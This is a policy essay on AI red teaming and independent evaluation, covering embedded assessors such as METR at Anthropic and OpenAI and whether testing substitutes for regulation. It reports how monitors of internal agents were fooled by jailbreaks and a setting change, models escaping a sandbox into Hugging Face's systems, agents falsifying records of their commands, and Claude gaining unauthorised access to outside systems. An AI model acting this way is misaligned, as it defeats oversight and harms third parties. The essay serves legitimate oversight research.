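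Negotiation may have taken some of the 18 days, so a cooperative company might be quicker. Repair time also depends on the flaw. OpenAI fixed the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, so testers could have reported those as late as day 28. A fixed window therefore works best for simple flaws and worst for weaknesses in the model itself, which take longest to repair and which skilled testers may find only after weeks of failed attempts.

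The UK institute and OpenAI met weekly while working on biological safeguards from May to August 2025. A 30-day window would have allowed only about four of those meetings. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the American review may be too short to identify risks.

The 30-day window ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so testers could keep working during a limited release, before the public gets the model. A longer window also has drawbacks, especially when defenders need the new model to find flaws in their own systems. An alternative is to keep the 30 days but stop the clock when testers report a severe flaw, and restart it when the developer delivers a repair. The developer would then have a reason to repair the flaw quickly, and testers would still get to retest after a late finding.

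### More attacks, the same reviewers

Automation saves attackers time. The British testers could not have typed thousands of prompts by hand in an afternoon. But somebody still has to judge the answers. Putting Scale's 600 questions to 30 models would produce 18,000 answers. At five minutes per answer, one chemist would need 1,500 hours, or ten months of work, to read them. IFP notes that evaluators may also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty.

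Suppose an agency has ten people. Six attack models and find 12 problems a week, two judge how serious the problems are, and two follow up the repairs. Each pair can handle 12 problems a week, so the agency keeps up. New software then lets two attackers find 60 problems a week. If the other four attackers leave or start testing more models, the agency still completes only 12 cases a week and its backlog grows by at least 48. If two of them move to judging severity and two to following up repairs, the agency completes 24 cases a week, which is twice as many as before, although findings have increased fivefold.

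The people who attack a model may not have the skills for the other jobs. Someone who is good at tricking chatbots may know little about anthrax, and training a biologist takes longer than installing a new algorithm. AI models can do some of the sorting, such as grouping near-identical findings or discarding obvious refusals, so that specialists can focus on the difficult cases. People need to check the models' judgements regularly, because a grading model that misses one kind of dangerous answer will repeat the mistake thousands of times.

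Developers face the same problem when the findings reach them. In ordinary software, problems reported in bulk have often gone unfixed. If an agency forwards 60 findings a week, the company may deal with the easy ones first. The agency would probably do better to group them by cause and send the five or six that matter most.

Automation helps most directly with retesting. Once testers have recorded a set of attacks, a computer can rerun them after every repair and update, along with thousands of harmless requests. This costs little beyond the computing and frees people to invent new attacks. Retesting works only if the developer keeps giving the agency access after release and tells it when the model has changed.

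## Independent assessors and the duty to answer their findings

Testers who work inside a company can most easily keep the access that retests require. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, piloted the first one in March 2026. For three weeks, one METR employee attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

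The tester could change a single setting to make an agent's activity look like a kind that the monitors were unlikely to check. Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, which also missed subagents (helpers to which an agent delegates parts of its task). METR called the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester who could only send prompts from outside would probably never have found it.

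That summer, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. They found "a number of novel vulnerabilities", according to METR's *Updates*. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not checked this. The evaluators had enough access to find the flaws but no guarantee that they could retest the system.

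### What embedded evaluators would examine

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, want embedded assessments to cover at least how a developer monitors its internal agents, how it limits what they can do, and how well its models are aligned.

To assess monitoring, evaluators would measure how much activity the monitors cover, how often they miss harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews the alerts in time. A developer's own figures can be misleading. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic went unmonitored. In July 2026, its models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reported figure did not cover those tests, and OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, had not been running on them.

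Evaluators would also try to escape from the sandboxes a company uses and check whether an agent can obtain passwords, data or computing power that its task doesn't require. They would test alignment throughout a model's development, not only once the model is finished.

Independent assessors would need the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. A developer that refused a request would have to explain why. METR and Redwood had much less access when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own commands. The investigators relied on often unreliable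 AI agents to help analyse the material, at a cost of about $400,000.

### Terms that protect both sides

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company and its evaluators agree in advance on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection. The company will probably worry most about its trade secrets, because evaluators working in its office may overhear unrelated conversations. It can require them to use company laptops, screen what they take out of the building and make them wait before joining a competitor. US law has a similar rule for certain senior bank examiners, who must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

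Evaluators' records can also end up in court. A federal judge once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that allows them takes a legal risk that its more secretive competitors avoid.

Charnock and colleagues mention that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This protection might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it could do a lot of damage because the published reports would no longer be a fair sample. Suppose five of 20 assessments find serious flaws, and companies withdraw from four of those five. The public then sees 16 reports, only one of them bad, and the share of developers with serious flaws appears to be about 6% instead of 25%.

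### How a finding can require an answer

Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer make a senior safety employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then report its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, the most serious concerns would go to a government body if no one else had dealt with them.

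The evaluators still could not order a repair, but a named person would have to accept or reject each finding in public. The developer could no longer quietly ignore findings, as the FAA's headquarters did with its red team's reports.

A quarterly report may come too late for a dangerous flaw, so individual findings need their own deadlines. Suppose evaluators report on March 1 that an agent can switch off its own monitoring:

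| Duty | In this invented example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of safety has to answer | Each team waits for another to reply |
| Written answer | By March 15, she accepts the finding or gives reasons for rejecting it | The company neither disputes the finding nor acts on it |
| Deadline for the repair | April 15 | The repair stays "in progress" |
| Retest | The evaluators repeat the attack by April 30 | They have to take the company's word |
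| Escalation | If she misses a date, the board committee gets the evaluators' original report | The only people who know are the ones who missed the date |
| Publication | The next quarterly report lists the finding as open or closed | Customers and regulators can't tell which it is |

Rejecting a finding and giving reasons counts as answering it, since the evaluators may be wrong. The duty to answer would be stronger if the evaluators could publish a reply.

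### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He committed Anthropic to doing so immediately, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's commitment as ongoing. OpenAI's work with METR and Redwood in July and August came before Altman's promise, so that work isn't evidence that OpenAI has kept the promise.

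On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria for independence bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

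Сизов (2026) quotes the terms for publication in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

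### METR's October review

Five days after that announcement, METR published a review written under older, weaker terms. It examined part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the company's models up to July 15. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported the new rating with eight claims, including that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment.

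Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not inspect the company's systems. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method, which did not affect the conclusions.

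METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If that is right, the next, more capable model could pose a higher risk even with the same safeguards. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

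The public could not check one of the reasons for this judgement. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned from METR's review that the examples were unfavourable, but not what had happened in them. Without the review, they would have had only the more reassuring public version.

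The review was also limited to one section of the risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was in another section. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not covered chats with its contractors. An assessor asked about misalignment may not address a failure like that, so whoever sets the scope strongly influences what the assessment can find.

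### More access and more redactions

METR's next assessment, published on November 5, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more information than before, with extensive non-public data in addition to the internal risk report. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the result as development twice as fast as the year before.

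METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories it had described in October.

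Anthropic's reason is serious. A detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which might increase the risk METR was assessing. But when the subject of an assessment is a trade secret, even a narrow exception for trade secrets can cover most of the evidence.

METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. This matters because METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

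Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned of this problem in September. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore partly a personal judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better standards. Reviewers who could see the redacted material but did not work for METR or Anthropic would be a partial substitute for making it public.

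Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations.

### What changed at Anthropic

It is unclear whether Anthropic changed its monitoring or its tests because of the October review. The terms METR disclosed gave Anthropic rights over publication but included no duty to respond. METR's main criticism, that the evidence was weak, would also be hard to resolve with a single fix because it calls for better tests, which may take months to develop.

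Earlier reviews seem to have led to changes in Anthropic's documents. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, some of which had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review that took those changes into account. Correcting a report is useful, but it makes a model safer only if someone then makes a different decision about the model.

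The clearest example of action began before METR, the outside assessor, had found anything. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic notified those affected and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, but found no others of similar severity.

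In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This second finding calls for a more specific answer, because a rule that depends on a threshold can't work properly while the company and its assessor disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Under a duty to answer, Anthropic would have until a fixed date to accept METR's view or publish its reasons for rejecting it, and a body such as its board would have to settle any remaining disagreement.

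### Evaluation on the company's terms

Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers' control over outside evaluations is a problem even before anyone writes a report. These evaluations usually happen because a developer invites or pays for them, and in both cases the developer largely decides who the evaluators are, what they examine, what they may publish and how to interpret the results. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that embedding evaluators inside the company could make this control seem normal and reinforce the idea that independent evaluation exists mainly to serve developers.

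A hospital that buys an AI model needs to know how the model performs with its own patients and staff. The hospital rarely has the developer's internal information, and an evaluator working in the developer's offices to study rogue agents is unlikely to answer the hospital's questions.

Kalkar and colleagues instead want governments to develop independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. These are some of the conditions they propose:

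- A separate body decides which organisations qualify and checks that they continue to meet the standard.
- Lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need verification, so that verifiers don't choose which risks deserve regulation.
- Verifiers are financially independent of the companies they evaluate.
- Verifiers issue their findings whether or not they are favourable, and document the basis for each.
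- Each finding applies only to a particular version and use of a system, and verification continues after release.

The last of these conditions would bar a company from using a good result for one model to advertise another. Whether a model needs verification would also depend on its use. For example, the same model might need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

Kalkar and colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organisations like theirs could gain work from such a system. They acknowledge that much of the knowledge needed to design it does not yet exist. Some states have started anyway:

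| Law or bill | Who must have an assessment | Who chooses or approves the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, passed September 2026 | Nobody | A state agency designates qualified organisations |
| Connecticut's HB 5222, passed May 2026 | Pilot programme | The state selects up to five organisations |
| Illinois's SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer hires a qualified auditor |
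| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress | Large frontier developers, every six months | The Commerce Department licenses the organisations |

California will license assessors but won't require companies to use them. Illinois will require companies to have an audit but lets them hire their own auditor. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring the audit and assigning the auditor itself.

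### Who can dismiss the assessor

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the bluntest case that METR depends too much on Anthropic, arguing that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors might require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

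Money is probably a smaller problem for METR than access, since it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. METR can't do this kind of assessment without Anthropic's permission. An evaluator in that position may soften a criticism to avoid losing access, perhaps without noticing. METR's record is some evidence against this, because in October it published harsh conclusions that Anthropic could have vetoed. But a company that tolerates criticism when the risk is low may not tolerate a finding that would delay its most important product.

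An evaluator appointed by the state would be harder to dismiss but might learn less. According to Сизов, Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Employees may be more careful with a state evaluator whose report could lead to a fine, and the company's lawyers may insist on attending every interview. A legal right to see documents would not make up for losing engineers' casual remarks, such as a comment that one of the monitors often fails.

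Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work among the bank's staff, but the regulator appoints them and the bank can't remove them for an unwelcome finding. Anthropic has given embedded evaluators similar access, but they don't have a regulator's authority behind them.

A company could close part of that gap without waiting for a law. It could give the evaluators a three-year contract, pay any costs in advance, and agree to dismiss them only if an outside arbitrator found that they had committed a specified breach, such as leaking trade secrets. If the contract could not be renewed, the evaluators would have less reason to please the company towards the end of it. But the company would then lose people who had spent three years learning how its systems work, and their successors would need time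 to catch up.

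## Whether red teaming takes the place of governance

A company that invites assessors or tests its own models can cite that work when legislators propose a binding law. Critics suspect that much red teaming mainly serves this purpose. Their charge combines three claims:

1. Red teaming is too vague to assure anyone that a model is safe.
2. It lets companies appear accountable while they keep control of every decision that follows.
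3. It draws attention away from harms that adversarial tests can't show.

Claims about the quality of red teaming and claims about governance need separate evidence, because a company could run precise tests and ignore the results, and a regulator with full control over testing could still miss the harms those tests would find.

### The "security theater" charge

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the term "red-teaming" eight times and told agencies to develop guidelines for it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether the practice was concrete enough to build regulation on. They applied the term "security theater" to AI. The term refers to measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

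They examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the public one at DEF CON in 2023. They also surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks.

The exercises had little in common. One looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Two ran for six or seven months before release, but crowdsourced testers spent only about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some of these testers kept provoking the same kind of harm because it was easy. The organisers published examples of harmful answers in three of the six cases, including one in which Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks.

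All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often gave no details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether the repairs were adequate. Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the test as assurance without saying what it found or fixed.

The release of all six models is weaker evidence than it may seem. If companies held back 10% of the models in which red teams found problems, there would still be a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that all six would be released. The researchers also found their cases through public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly drops a model has little reason to publish a report about it.

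The survey was more favourable to red teaming than the phrase "security theater" suggests. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but objected to its use as a "catch-all response to quiet all regulatory concerns about model safety". They listed questions for organisers, including how much risk is acceptable, who is responsible for fixing problems and how to tell whether the fixes worked.

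### Whether the practice is still too vague

When NIST asked for comments on red teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted more concrete guidance. If these companies were unsure what the term required, a customer could learn little from being told that a model had been red-teamed.

Some of this has changed since 2024. Safety frameworks now link certain test results to release rules, and European law requires adversarial testing of the largest models, though both leave much undefined. Anthropic has published the number of attempts and hours that testers spent on its classifiers, which is much more informative than saying only that a test took place. OpenAI has shelved a model after internal tests, which may have included red teaming.

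Research has changed less. In 2026, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that most of it still emphasised benchmarks and attack success rates. The charge of vagueness therefore applies less than it once did to the best-documented tests of catastrophic misuse, but it still applies to many other exercises called red teaming.

A strict definition would also limit what red teams can discover. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) points out that military red teams deliberately work outside standard procedures, because their job is to notice what routine checks have missed. A regulator that prescribed every prompt could compare results across companies but would find few unexpected problems. It could instead leave the method open and standardise the report, requiring every company to state what it tested, for how long, what it found and what it changed.

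Even a detailed report would not prove that a model is safe. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that proving safety takes a separate stage of measurement after the red teaming.

### Who controls what happens next

Feffer and colleagues noted that, because of conflicting interests, internal red teams may never recommend blocking a release, while external teams may be more willing to recommend it but often lack the power to make it happen.

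They also describe what followed when researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. The researchers published their paper 90 days after they first reported the problem, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make the attack less likely to work only after the paper was out. OpenAI also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks, so anyone who repeats the attack to check the repair breaches those terms.

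Singh and colleagues did the fullest study of what testers learn about how their findings are handled. The research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. Most of the interviews took place in 2023, so they describe an early period. The practitioners discussed three things a company should do with a finding: measure the problem, reduce it and disclose it.

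A single shocking answer is easy to understand but rarely enough to change a policy, because colleagues push back. Staff have to look for similar failures, decide whether they form a pattern and label them, which can take a long time. Measuring one harm first delays work on the others, so whoever sets the order has a lot of influence over whose problem gets fixed, even if every finding is recorded.

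To mitigate harms, developers often change the system around a model instead of the model itself, but this can go wrong too. Google tried to make Gemini's pictures of people more diverse, reportedly by adding terms to users' prompts, and in February 2024 Gemini produced images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Mitigation is also difficult because, according to a practitioner who trains models, the people who know how to reduce harm work far from the customers, and the people with power over how customers use the model lack that knowledge.

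Contract testers seldom heard what happened to their findings. Developers told one tester that they might use his team's prompts to update the safety filters. Changes to the content policy also seemed possible, but he never learned whether the developers made either change.

Companies usually decide what to publish. They also ask contract testers to sign confidentiality agreements, which makes it easier to share unfinished models. But testers often chose not to tell the company about a safety issue because they might want to discuss it publicly later and feared that doing so would break the agreement.

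These interviews show only what testers knew, and a company may have repaired a flaw without telling them. Requiring companies to publish every failure could also lead them to choose easier tests. Singh and colleagues cite organisations that took machines offline before a security test to avoid an embarrassing result.

A company can still tell the tester who found a problem whether it accepted her finding and what it changed, without publishing the attack. If nobody outside the company can learn even that much, outsiders cannot hold it to account, even if its repairs are good.

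### What two public events changed

Public events let hundreds of people see the failures for themselves, which seems to offer a way around company control. However, the two results of the DEF CON exercise that Singh and colleagues name do not show that any of the companies involved repaired its model. The organisers released a dataset of conversations that had drawn out harmful content, and in 2024 the data became the basis of a bounty programme. Both can help people find more problems.

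Participants also gained something. One student reported that many of her peers planned to start projects on generative AI when they returned to college. A security specialist valued the event for showing people how easily they could make a model say anything, so that they might trust it less. Another student liked the idea of changing who had power over AI, but suspected that behind the friendly appearance the companies were "just harvesting data".

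In February 2024, the non-profit SeedAI and the local group Black Tech Street held an event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They called it "purple teaming" because it was meant to be more collaborative than a contest between red attackers and blue defenders. One task was to use a language model to plan the launch of a business. When a participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, the model could not answer.

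The published account of the Greenwood event describes what people learned but mentions no change to a model. One participant found much of the event too advanced for beginners and compared it to giving "caviar to a baby". People who are still learning how chatbots work are unlikely to influence a company's decisions about them.

Both events were partly classes, so it would be unfair to judge them by the number of bugs they fixed. But teaching people about AI doesn't in itself give them any control over it. The White House announced the DEF CON exercise among its actions on responsible AI. White House official Alan Mislove later wrote, according to ExecutiveGov, that external red teaming was effective at detecting risks such as bias and privacy violations. He may well have been right, but someone still has to act on the risks after they are detected.

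### Collecting input and letting people deliberate

*Experimental Publics*, a paper that draws on much of the same fieldwork, distinguishes two uses of public feedback. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve a system. The developer turns people's concerns into something it can count or train on, such as a dataset or the rate at which a model breaks a policy. In deliberative feedback, which is part of public oversight, people start from a model's answer and discuss what they want from such systems and how to hold those in power to account.

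For example, a developer collecting input in Greenwood could record that its model lacked information about Oscarville and add sources. If the community deliberated, it could also ask whether it wanted these family stories in a commercial product, who should check them and what the company owed in return. It might decide that the model should not have the stories at all, a decision that would not come from a dataset of failed prompts.

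The paper connects this distinction to an argument from the 1920s. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, thought modern life was too complex for citizens to have an informed opinion on every public question, and wanted experts to govern. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts who never hear what people need end up governing in the interests of a few.

Few members of the public can judge whether an AI system's recipe for a pathogen would work, and showing it to them would be dangerous. But an expert in pathogens has no special authority on which stereotypes people should have to tolerate. *Experimental Publics* treats expert and public feedback as complementary.

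Most public red teaming collects input. Singh and colleagues compare it to reporting posts on social media, where a complicated objection becomes one more label in a dataset. Companies also usually involve the public after they have built the system, when it is too late for the public to influence whether it should be built. Deliberation alone would not give the public control, because a company can listen to a public meeting and then do nothing.

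### Harms that an attack can't show

The third claim concerns what testers look for. Of the 104 papers in the 2024 survey, 69 dealt with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 with harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. Another 14 covered both and two covered neither. Red teamers don't ignore social harms, but they are more likely to miss those that don't appear in any single answer.

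Feffer and colleagues give reliance on the same models and AI's effects on the environment as examples of problems that red teaming alone can't address. To illustrate the first, suppose ten employers use AI to screen job applicants. If each uses a different model that wrongly rejects a random 5% of good applicants, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes every time, all ten reject the same 5%. Testers would measure a 5% error rate in either case.

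Many of the individuals who answered NIST's request for comments objected to malicious deepfakes and to companies taking training data from the web without permission. Testing was not their main concern. A red team can show that a model reproduces an artist's work, but it can't decide whether the company should have paid the artist.

Some harms also occur in ordinary use. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A careful tester might have caught the mistake, but only a body with legal authority could hold the airline legally responsible for it.

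In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two research organisations, held an online workshop to advise the UK government on AI risks. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion. Participants considered red teaming useful for known and medium-term risks, but limited for unknown and chronic ones. They concluded that it is "not a governance mechanism in itself", and that any legal requirements should focus on risk management as a whole rather than on one method.

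This judgement came from people at a one-day event, not from an experiment, but the reasoning is sound because testing alone doesn't compensate victims or compel a company to change. The European law partly follows the workshop's advice by combining adversarial testing with incident reports and powers for the Commission.

To prove that red teaming diverts attention from other harms, critics would have to show that people neglected those harms because they were busy with red teaming. The limits of red teaming don't prove this. Friedler and colleagues observed in 2023 that people calling for measures as different as civil rights enforcement, privacy protection and bans on AI were promoting red teaming. This hints at how the diversion might happen, since a method that appeals to all these groups can postpone the argument about which measures to adopt. But each group could also use the results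 to make its own case.

### Decoupling

Sociologists who study organisations use the term decoupling for a gap between what an organisation officially does and what it actually does or achieves. An organisation may adopt a policy and not carry it out, or carry it out faithfully without serving the policy's purpose.

xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised test results is an example of a policy that a company did not carry out. The Chinese testers with their list of banned words and the FAA's red team did carry out their instructions, but harmful answers could still pass and the holes in airport security remained.

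An inspector who asks only whether a company ran its tests would catch missing tests, but would also have to ask what happened to the findings and whether users are any safer. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teaming could be "a waste of time" because developers had not created the feedback loops to act on it.

A company can run impressive tests but make few repairs simply because testing has a budget and a deadline, while each repair competes with new features for engineers' time. "Theater" is a misleading word for this second gap because it suggests that somebody is pretending, when the testers may be skilled and the managers sincere.

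A safety policy that a company publishes mainly for its reputation can still come to constrain the company. If the company ignores the policy, staff and journalists can quote it, and under California's law the attorney general can seek penalties.

### The case for red teaming

The main defence of red teaming is that legislators need evidence to write rules. They can't sensibly set a limit on dangerous answers without knowing how often models give them and how hard people have to try to get them. GAO's test of four chatbots gave Congress a concrete example. Even the European Commission's power to demand test records is of little use if a developer never tested seriously.

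Red teaming may also be the only check where no law applies. President Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share red-team results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, written that year, argued that red teaming would remain fundamental to understanding AI systems whatever happened to policy. Companies continued to test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 although no law required it to, and without internal tests it would probably have released the model to customers.

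Practitioners also have few good alternatives to red teaming. An industry practitioner working on AI safety told Singh and colleagues that it makes up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models. If companies stopped red teaming because it falls short of governance, they would know less about their products, and there would still be no regulator.

This is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't show that testing is enough. A company can stop a voluntary check when it becomes expensive, or keep the check and ignore the result. Better tests would not have changed the attitude of the Chinese shopping company that was content to be the second-worst in its industry.

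### How to tell substitution from support

To show that red teaming takes the place of governance, critics need evidence about what would have happened without it. The absence of a law is not enough, since legislators may fail to act for many other reasons. These observations would be more informative:

| What to examine | Suggests substitution | Suggests support |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Delays are as common after good results as after bad ones | Bad results lead to more delays |
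| Lobbying | Companies cite their tests as a reason to drop a binding rule | Lawmakers use test results to write one |
| Budgets | Spending on tests grows while spending on repairs and complaints shrinks | Both grow |
| Harms outside the tests | Staff dismiss complaints because the model "passed" | Another process deals with them |

Red teaming may improve safety inside a company while weakening governance outside it. The company's engineers could fix every serious problem it finds while its lobbyists cite the same tests to argue against a law.

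New York's RAISE Act would be a good case to study, because the governor negotiated the removal of its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Letters and meeting records would be direct evidence that red teaming took the place of governance if they showed that companies persuaded her to remove the ban by pointing to their own testing. If she acted for other reasons, such as fear of losing investment, red teaming had little influence on the decision. The European Union is evidence that red teaming doesn't inevitably replace governance, because lawmakers there made adversarial testing a legal duty.

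A company could make a simple comparison by counting the releases it delays. Suppose it tests 40 models and major updates and finds serious problems in 20. If it delays two releases with serious problems and two without, the findings apparently don't affect its release decisions. If it delays 12 with serious problems and two without, they probably do. The count should also include problems that developers fixed without a delay, since a company that fixes flaws quickly may never need to postpone a launch.

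Companies should already have most of these figures. A regulator with the power to demand documents could collect them without running new tests, and so could evaluators with employee-like access if the company let them publish the totals.
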